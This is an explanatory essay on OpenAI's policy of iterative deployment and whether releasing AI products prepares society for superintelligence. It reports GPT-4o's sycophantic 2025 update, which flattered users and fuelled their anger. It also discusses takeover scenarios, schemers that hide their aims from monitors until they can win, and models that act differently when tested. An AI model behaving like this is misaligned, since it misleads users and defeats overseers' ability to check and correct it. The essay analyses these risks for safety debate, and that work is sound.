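# Releasing AI products widely as a way to prepare society for superintelligence

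## The argument for releasing AI products, and where it came from

Some AI developers hold that the best way to prepare society for superintelligence is to release each new AI system widely as it arrives. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the most capable humans across nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made this case in public for years, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated it on 26 April 2026. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that society needs time to contend with each successive level of AI capability, understand it, integrate it and work out a way forward.

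OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. A developer releases each new level of capability so that the developer and society can learn from it before the next one. Altman wrote that OpenAI must also build safe systems and keep working on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to solve serious problems together with governments and rival developers before it goes further.

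His second reason for wide access has little to do with preparation. He wants people at large, rather than a handful of companies, to hold the power that superintelligence brings. One can accept that and still doubt that releasing products prepares anyone for superintelligence. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* (2026) points to an option he leaves out, many competing providers, and also treats the principles as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it benefits commercially from the theory that selling access is a safety measure. The theory may still be true, but this commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from outside the company.

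### Forms of release

"Release" can refer to several different actions. Suppose a developer has just trained a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time) that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The developer has five broad options.

| Form | What the developer does with the imagined model | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Keeps it unreleased and uses it for its own work, including AI research | Its own staff |
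| Restricted access | Gives the model, or only its flaw-finding ability, to users it has selected, such as banks and software maintainers | The selected users |
| Staged release | Releases it in steps: a smaller version first, or one without flaw-finding, or one group of users at a time | A group that grows with each step |
| Wide release | Puts it in a chat product or a paid programming interface (API) | The general public |
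| Open weights | Publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced | Anyone with the hardware to run it, who can then also modify it |

Developers can combine these options. Staged release concerns the timing of access and restricted access concerns who gets it, so a developer can start with a few selected firms and open the model to the general public some months later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the most advanced systems are often deployed internally first, whatever form of release follows. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best released one, and when it is wide, the public's experience of AI is out of date.

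Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open access makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. With hosted or API access, the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use, limit it and cut a user off. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can no longer do this, and users can more easily disable its safety controls. Releases also do not always go as planned. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

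Open-weight models often don't reach the most people, even though they come with the fewest restrictions. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, separates availability from accessibility. An open-weight model can be useless to someone who lacks the hardware, an interface or the skill to run it, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass public, including criminals. The argument about preparation depends on ordinary people's contact with AI, so it supports wide release much more than it supports open weights. *Beyond Release* also ties the scale of access to the ability to manage risks and intervene. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the form of release as one layer of protection among several, alongside technical safeguards and controls outside the model, such as those on the reagents for a biological attack.

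### What counts as preparation

Preparation has three parts. Public understanding means that people know roughly what AI systems can do and where they are heading. Governance readiness means having relevant laws and institutions competent to apply them. Practical defences are things like patched software or stocks of medicine. Altman's examples are mostly practical defences. He wants developers to use new models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and he wants countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Progress on one part need not bring progress on another; for example, a country whose citizens use chatbots every day may not have passed any relevant laws.

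*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact definition of a closely related idea, adaptation. It means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a "given level of diffusion", that is, once the capability has spread to a certain extent. Adaptive measures avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy it afterwards. Against AI-written fraud, for instance, a criminal penalty might discourage the attempt, a mail filter might stop it and an insurance scheme might repay the victims. Wide release raises the level of diffusion, so it has to produce enough adaptation to make up for the harm that the extra diffusion brings, either at once or later, when the systems are stronger.

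Releasing a product also teaches its developer, which is a separate benefit from preparing society. A company that watches a million people try to get around its filters can build better filters, and its next model may be safer as a result. But society is no better prepared for superintelligence unless the company shares what it learned, for example by publishing it or answering a regulator's questions. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists the two benefits separately among its three reasons for iterative deployment: to improve the company's own understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands.

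### From GPT-2 to the 2026 principles

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a much smaller version and held back the full model, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was concerned about malicious use, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for a discussion.

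OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2 in steps. A version with 124 million parameters came out with the announcement, and versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August. (OpenAI's early posts give the three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) The full model came out on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Between releases, outside partners studied the larger versions. OpenAI's six-month follow-up (2019) reported that researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. It also said that OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated the model.

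By November the case for holding back had weakened. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to go ahead in its post on the final release (2019). But a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI completed its staged release to give the field an example of the process.

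The idea of preparing society goes back to at least 2019. In its May update that year, OpenAI described its partners as working on "societal preparedness" for large language models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from outside the company, interprets the small first release as an attempt to allow time for testing, defence against misuse and society to adapt.

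OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called the product the latest step in iterative deployment and said it wanted feedback from users to learn about the system's strengths, weaknesses and risks. The post does not mention preparing society. The company also did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, staff bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Many employees, some in safety roles, had not noticed the launch.

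OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made the social argument at length. OpenAI used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the good and bad of these systems, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are relatively low. It also argued that planning without experience would go badly, since most expert predictions had been wrong so far, and it wanted as few situations as possible in which humanity gets only one attempt. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if deployment came to do more harm than good by empowering malicious actors, disrupting society or accelerating an unsafe race.

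The safety statement of March 2025 added a theory of why release should work. In this theory, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers learn from each system about the next. But the statement calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says that if the risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may limit a model to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself.

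The April 2026 principles widened the policy into what Altman calls resilience, a society-wide effort to defend against new risks, and he acknowledged that OpenAI may one day have to limit its users' freedom to support that effort. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares the text with the company's 2018 charter and finds less about long-term safety and more about prosperity and the distribution of power. The emphasis had shifted again by the end of the year. In August, Altman still credited releasing products to real users for OpenAI's progress on safety, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* (2026), though he added that the company would have to decide when to delay. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (2026) reported that he said in November that treating the next four years like the last four would be "very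 bad". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and calls for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The essay bases its argument on these rules rather than on gradual release, though the two could be compatible.

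### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's account of its caution over GPT-2 has changed. In the 2025 statement, it attributed that caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump, in which case developers could only practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. A year later, Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

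Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, objected to the 2025 version. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as calling the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution came from thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

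The 2019 posts support Brundage's account of the motive. They discuss fake news, spam and impersonation, and their reasoning doesn't involve a sudden arrival of AGI. They support his account of the method less clearly. In February, OpenAI withheld the full model and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" first appears in the May update, and MIT Technology Review (2019) described it at the time as a revision of the company's stance. Altman's remark that OpenAI discovered the strategy along the way fits this sequence fairly well.

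It is harder to tell whether the worry was misplaced. OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The lack of strong evidence over those nine months could mean that the caution was unnecessary or that it worked. Several groups could have undercut the delay by publishing their own copies, but Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also held back their large models, so OpenAI's example may have influenced them. Critics at the time thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

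The disagreement over GPT-2 matters because each account supports a different release policy. If OpenAI was wrong to hold the model back, it should release models sooner. If GPT-2 was the first success of iterative deployment, then that policy has always included holding a model back while other people study it. Brundage feared that OpenAI had begun to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted a delay would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

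### Six premises

OpenAI states some steps of the argument in its documents and assumes others. To conclude that widely releasing each successive frontier model is the best way to prepare society for superintelligence, a defender needs the following steps.

1. *Superintelligence will arrive through a series of systems whose lessons carry over.* Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's would be.
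2. *Release reveals harms that testing misses, at a tolerable cost.* There are two claims here, and the second is the more disputed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected in the same article that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them.
3. *People learn what AI can do by using it.* OpenAI's 2023 document relies on this when it speaks of people personally experiencing benefits and downsides.
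4. *That understanding becomes laws, institutions and defences in time.* "In time" means before superintelligence arrives, which is a much stricter test than "eventually".
5. *Release does not speed up development or weaken safety work by more than preparation gains.* Suppose release brings superintelligence a year closer. The shorter period with release must then yield more preparation than the longer period would have yielded without it.
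6. *No narrower form of release does as well.* The rivals are to keep models inside the company until the end, as Safe Superintelligence Inc. set out to do, and to give them to selected users first, as several developers did with their strongest models in 2026.

A defender can give up some of these and keep a weaker conclusion. Giving up the sixth weakens it least. Wide release may then still be a good way to prepare, and better than secrecy, but not the best. Without the first, the defender loses the specific claim about superintelligence, but release could still prepare people for the AI of the next few years, and a competent regulator built for today's systems might be of some use against later ones.

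If either the third premise or the first half of the second is false, the other can partly make up for it. If ordinary users learn little from chatbots, officials and security engineers may still learn from the failures that release exposes. The fourth premise would then need rewording, since specialists would be the ones who gained the understanding. If release exposes few new harms, the public may still learn more about what AI can do. Without the fourth premise, the public would know more but be hardly better protected.

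The argument has no such room with the fifth premise, or with the second premise's claim that the harm is tolerable. If release loses more time than it gains, or does more damage than the lessons are worth, wide release will leave society worse prepared than it would have been, even if the other premises are all true.

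## Whether lessons from today's systems carry over to superintelligence

Learning from today's AI prepares people for superintelligence only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. OpenAI argued in its March 2025 safety statement that they will be. It contrasted a "discontinuous" world, with the sudden jump it had once expected, with a "continuous" one, in which each system is somewhat more useful than the last.

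If AI progress comes in a sudden jump, releasing a chatbot teaches little about superintelligence, so the lessons can't justify much risk. If progress is gradual, a company that holds a model back also gives up what it would have learned from releasing it, and OpenAI concludes that deployment helps safety. It compared the launch of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a sudden jump thought the launch was bad for safety, while people who expected gradual progress thought it was a chance to learn.

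But progress can be continuous in one respect and not in another. A model's skill at predicting text might improve steadily while new abilities appear without warning. Even if abilities also improve steadily, they might eventually lead to the first failure too large to recover from. OpenAI's contrast doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and much of the disagreement is about them.

### Aircraft and Linux

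In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the co-founder of Safe Superintelligence Inc., the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for gradual release by comparing AI with other engineering fields. He couldn't think of another field that had made its end product safer mostly by thinking about safety. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. Patel thinks this is mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them, and he sees no clear reason why superhuman AI should be different. He added that hostile AI isn't the only danger, because nobody knows how people will interact with superintelligence or what they will do with it. Gradual access might spread out the impact and help people prepare.

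Sutskever's company planned to build superintelligence without selling weaker products first, but he said that any plan would include a gradual release, and that the plans differ in what a company releases first. He imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a gifted 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, and learns its jobs by trial and error after deployment. This leaves open how capable the first released system should be. If it is already strong enough to overpower people, it may be too late to correct it, even with a gradual release.

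The comparison with aircraft also depends on features of aviation that AI may lack. A crash kills the people on board, but others survive to study the wreckage and fix other aircraft of that type. Those aircraft then fly in the same physical conditions. Inspecting a wing also doesn't change how it behaves, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

### The objection from Yudkowsky and Soares

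In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, argue that trial and error stops working where it matters most. They distinguish the time before an AI can overpower its makers from the time after.

1. Before that point, a misbehaving AI does limited damage. Its developers can see what went wrong, correct it and try again.
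2. After that point, an AI that tries to take over can succeed, and then nobody is in a position to correct anything.
3. Developers can therefore test their alignment methods only on AI that cannot yet take over.
4. Those tests leave out something important. A weak AI with bad aims gains little by rebelling, since it would probably lose. Once it would win, it has a reason to rebel that it did not have in any test.
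5. The methods must therefore work the first time that developers rely on them after that point, under conditions in which nobody has tried them.

The book supports this with cases from engineering. Engineers can adjust a rocket much less after launch than before, however many simulations and laboratory tests they have run. The book discusses accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft for similar reasons. Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the point with Mars landings. Engineers can only approximate the planet's atmosphere until a craft enters it, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they had not anticipated everything. Adler reports that the book describes superintelligence as a harder problem than the most difficult space missions, which at least have precise engineering behind them.

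The book also illustrates the incentives to continue with people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where the ladder ends. In that situation, a long run of successful steps is no evidence that the next one is safe.

Yudkowsky had made the point earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote of the "first critical try". He did not claim that any of the difficulties he listed was impossible for human science to solve. He drew a comparison with activation functions, the small mathematical operations inside a neural network. For decades, most researchers used a complicated and fragile one, until the field discovered that a very simple one works much better. Alignment may have simple, robust solutions too, but he expects humanity will have to make its critical attempt before finding them.

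### Replies in defence of gradual learning

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, responded to the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He thinks the book draws a sharp division where there is a continuum. He argues that AI's skills don't line up with human ones, so they will pass the human level at different times rather than all at once. Meanwhile, people will be using AI to strengthen their defences and to study how to control AI. He adds that the book discusses reactors and spacecraft that failed but not the many that worked. In his view, that choice makes sense only if crossing a single threshold settles the outcome, and he doesn't think experience with AI so far supports this.

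Barak expects many failures of increasing size between a chatbot that leaks private data and an AI that kills everyone. In hacking, for instance, AI might first match a top human expert, then a top team and later a leading state, with enough time between these levels for people to notice and respond. Researchers could observe which alignment methods keep working as models get stronger. He does not believe that a method will work one day and fail completely after one more training run of a few hours, as he takes the book's fictional scenario to suggest.

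Barak also argued that the dangerous case, in which a model develops hidden aims and gives no warning, requires an odd combination of traits. The model must care only about taking over, identify with later models strong enough to succeed, and wait for them. It must also hide all this perfectly, although it isn't yet perfect at other tasks. Barak finds this very unlikely. He thinks it more plausible that developers see many failures and explain them away, so that humanity misses all of its many chances.

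Yudkowsky replied under the post that the two situations differ in whether "failure kills the observer", and that methods must work in both even if the transition between them is smooth. His objection is compatible with gradual growth in abilities, so showing that growth is gradual doesn't answer it. OpenAI must also show that lessons from recoverable failures apply to an unrecoverable one, which the March 2025 statement mostly assumes.

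Another participant in the discussion described a case to which Barak's reply applies less well. Suppose AIs with hidden aims cooperate with one another, can reliably avoid detection above some level of ability, X, and can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only the schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be a poor guide to the others, because they were caught partly for being bad at hiding. The participant agreed with Barak that researchers could probably study scheming in advance, but thought the research could easily go wrong, since developers might be in a great hurry and have few separate models to study.

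An AI might also try too early. If it expects stronger rivals to replace it, even a 10% chance of success could look like its best opportunity, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. Barak's critics acknowledged this possibility, but one thought a capable AI would generally avoid such an obviously poor strategy. How much warning we get therefore depends largely on how well AIs can hide their aims before they can win. The scenario with X and Y shows that a long silent period is possible, but not that it is likely.

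Barak's argument also holds only if people have enough time between levels of ability to learn from each one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that the pace of AI research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had doubled by October 2026. METR was unsure of the figure and thought the true one could be anywhere from a 30% speed-up to a tripling. If doubling the pace of research also doubles the pace of new models, a one-year gap between two levels of ability becomes six months. Progress could remain continuous and still be too fast for anyone to use the lessons.

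Other reviewers objected to the book's certainty. Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, writes that roughly the first two thirds of the book restate an argument from 2005 to 2008, in which an AI improves itself so rapidly that its values are warped beyond recognition. In a later comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she said the book had to prove that current techniques will necessarily fail and had not, though she would have agreed that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. A review in Lawfare likewise says the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

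These criticisms weaken the claim that disaster is certain. They do much less to support the first premise of the argument for release, because even a serious chance that lessons fail to transfer is a problem for a policy that depends on them. One commenter on Barak's post used the appeal to experience as a counterargument. He wanted current models to almost never fail at tasks within their abilities, which would mean no lies in their reasoning, no deleted codebases and no improper refusals. Developers have not yet met that standard in the easier cases, which is discouraging if today's experience is a guide to superintelligence.

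### What text prediction reveals about future abilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published evidence on continuity in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, as measured by log-perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction.

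The last column below converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | Fluent conversation | 37% |
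| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive reasoning in written steps | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A model that OpenAI tested on open mathematics problems | Groundbreaking results | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Future models | Unknown | About 50% |

These figures give some support to the case for gradual learning. One simple measure has tracked progress from the first ChatGPT to models that solve open mathematics problems, and the basic method of building them has stayed much the same. Superintelligence may continue this trend and be built in a similar way, in which case studying its predecessors is useful. Barak made a related argument that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, it is probably further away, and the current approach is less risky than people fear.

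The same figures also show that the measure is of little use for predicting specific abilities. Pachocki expects a move from only 47% to 50% to bring further transformative abilities, but he doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. It also wasn't clear beforehand at which scores the earlier abilities would appear. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only after it moved to the model that scored about 0.76. Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on its axis.

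People had the same argument earlier about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant considered the model only a year or two ahead of ordinary progress. Another answered that its impact had nothing to do with its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, on a standard collection of text. Both could be right, because a model can be close to the trend and still do things that the trend gave no reason to expect.

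Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers train and test on different data, so it is hard to compare their scores.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason in steps makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

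The last weakness matters most for continuity because the curve would flatten near the floor just as the leaps in ability grew larger, and a reader could mistake an acceleration for a slowdown. Outside researchers also doubt the measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

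The curve is also less smooth than the table suggests. On OpenAI's graph, the score barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training made the models much more capable. It then improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to AI automating the research. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text from a snapshot of its own code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. Newer models also divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which could distort the comparison if OpenAI did not correct for it.

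Even if the graph is accurate, the trend it shows may not continue. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, much as it suddenly began solving mathematics problems. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to keep up if development accelerated as much as it then could. This is part of his case for common limits on development.

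### Which lessons are likely to transfer

Lessons about human misuse have a good chance of carrying over, because fraudsters and propagandists want much the same things whatever tools they have. A bank that starts confirming large transfers through a second channel because of AI-generated voices will still benefit from doing so when the voices improve. The lessons help less against new kinds of attack, since learning to deal with phishing does little to prepare anyone for an engineered pathogen.

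Institutional practice should also transfer fairly well, because it depends on people and organisations rather than on a particular model. Developers can learn how to withdraw a faulty model quickly, and regulators can learn what information to demand after an accident and whom to call. These skills help only if someone notices the failure and has time to act, so they are more useful against the series of increasingly serious accidents that Barak expects than against the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

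Technical safety methods are harder to judge. Failure on weak models is a useful warning, but a method that works on them may still fail on stronger ones. A commenter on Barak's post noted that models often look good when developers optimise them lightly, then learn to exploit the measure of success when developers optimise harder. Barak's answer is to keep measuring as models grow. That can reveal a gradual decline in a method's effectiveness, provided the measurements remain reliable.

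Lessons from today's systems are least likely to carry over to the question of whether a model that can deceive its overseers is aligned. Most current evidence of alignment is good behaviour. A weak model may behave well because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it lacks the ability to pursue others. A model that understands its situation might also behave well because it expects to be tested, corrected or replaced. These explanations become harder to tell apart from behaviour alone as models become more capable.

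Pachocki's expectations support this worry. In the perplexity post, he predicts that the main current methods of auditing alignment will degrade further and that models will become more aware of when developers are testing or training them. According to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*, he had already argued in his September essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), that current methods can produce suitable behaviour in familiar conditions but don't guarantee that it will generalise reliably. The Diario TI article describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as promising but possibly fragile, since models might learn to reason in ways that the text doesn't reveal.

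Wide release could still expose a deceptive model that is careless, because millions of users create situations that no laboratory would think of. But a patient one would behave well with the public too, so its developers would learn little from a longer record of good behaviour. They would need other evidence, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings. One of Barak's critics said that he would think the world much saner if people fully understood even the smallest version of GPT-2. OpenAI published that model in 2019, so researchers can work on understanding it without releasing anything new.

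## What release reveals about harms, and who bears the cost

Wide release exposes many ordinary failures that testers miss, though it may not expose a deceptive model that waits to misbehave. The second premise of the argument for release relies on exposing those ordinary failures, and it also requires that the harm people suffer along the way be tolerable. Simple arithmetic shows why the size of a release matters so much to both claims.

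### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously bad advice in 1 in 100,000 conversations, at random, and that each failure harms one person and the developer recognises every failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* conversations is then 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

| Who talks to the chatbot | Conversations | Chance of finding the failure | Expected victims |
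|---|---|---|---|
| Testers in a laboratory | 10,000 | About 9.5% | None, since testers only play the part of users |
| Users in a limited release | 300,000 | About 95% | 3 |
| Users in a wide release | 10 million | Almost 100% | 100 |

The laboratory test will probably miss the failure. Even if 10,000 conversations show no failures, the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate. The limited release will very probably find it. Continuing to 10 million conversations raises the chance of finding it by five percentage points and harms about 97 more people. Rare failures are therefore a good reason for some release, but on a much smaller scale than a product launch.

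A popular product also passes the useful size very quickly. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* cites Altman's claim that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If each user had one conversation a week, ChatGPT would reach 300,000 conversations in under four minutes and 10 million in about two hours. No company can read complaints, find the cause and withdraw a model that fast.

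It is optimistic to assume that the developer recognises every failure. If it recognises only one in ten, it needs 3 million conversations for the same 95% chance, and 30 people come to harm. The expected number of victims by that point is about 3 divided by the share of failures that the developer recognises. It doesn't depend on the failure rate, because a rarer failure takes longer to find but harms people more slowly. Better monitoring and easier reporting raise the share of failures recognised, so fewer people are harmed before the developer learns of the problem.

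Testers can also do much better than chance if they know what to look for. If they write conversations in which the chatbot fails once in 100 attempts, they have a 95% chance of finding the problem within 300 conversations. Release is most valuable for failures that nobody thought to test for.

Harms that build up across a population may not be visible in any single conversation. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people with some problem from 1% to 1.1%. A well-run study would need roughly 160,000 users and as many non-users to detect this reliably. A limited release would be enough for such a study, and a wide one could make it harder by leaving few non-users for comparison. But some effects appear only when most people in a community use AI, as when schools give up on homework essays. Studying those effects requires widespread use, though a single city might be enough.

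All of this assumes that each failure harms one person. If one failure could kill thousands, even the limited release would put far too many lives at risk.

### GPT-3 and the misuse OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for the dangers it had studied, such as misleading political content and malware, but it also found people using the model to create spam for dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies. It had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

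OpenAI also limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce, because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. The company came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. Academic benchmarks had also often been a poor guide to the misuse OpenAI saw in practice.

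OpenAI concluded in a post that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the post, later criticised the company's account of GPT-2, so this view had support among people who also wanted caution.

But GPT-3 started as a private beta, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list only after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The episode therefore supports learning from real users on a much smaller scale than ChatGPT's. The account of it is also OpenAI's own and contains no incident statistics. OpenAI said at the time that it was exploring ways to share these statistics, and sharing them would have helped outsiders prepare too.

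### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

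OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through testing:

- The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI ran before deployment specifically measured sycophancy.
- OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users (an A/B test). They seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

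OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a risk. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for a while. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, in which it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

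Defenders of release can point out that wide use exposed the problem within three days. OpenAI also said it had learned that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had seen a year earlier. Changes in how the public uses a product are hard to discover in a laboratory.

Still, sycophancy wasn't so rare that finding it required a huge number of conversations. The A/B test was already a small release to real users, and it missed the problem because OpenAI looked mainly at whether users liked the model. Users who enjoy flattery have no reason to report it, so adding more of them to that test would have produced more thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI might have caught the problem without any release by testing for sycophancy directly or by paying more attention to the expert testers.

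Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. Its launch-blocking safety tests had previously focused on direct harm by malicious users. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models before launch, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

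### Users in distress

A model that validates everything a user says is especially dangerous for someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of the percentage of its users in such states. The last column below applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users in a given week | Number of people |
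|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These groups overlap. The numbers also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since any population of this size includes many people in crisis, and OpenAI gave no comparison with non-users. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but the estimate doesn't measure how many people sought such help. The totals are also uncertain. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the results significantly, and a detector that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users would produce the entire 0.07%.

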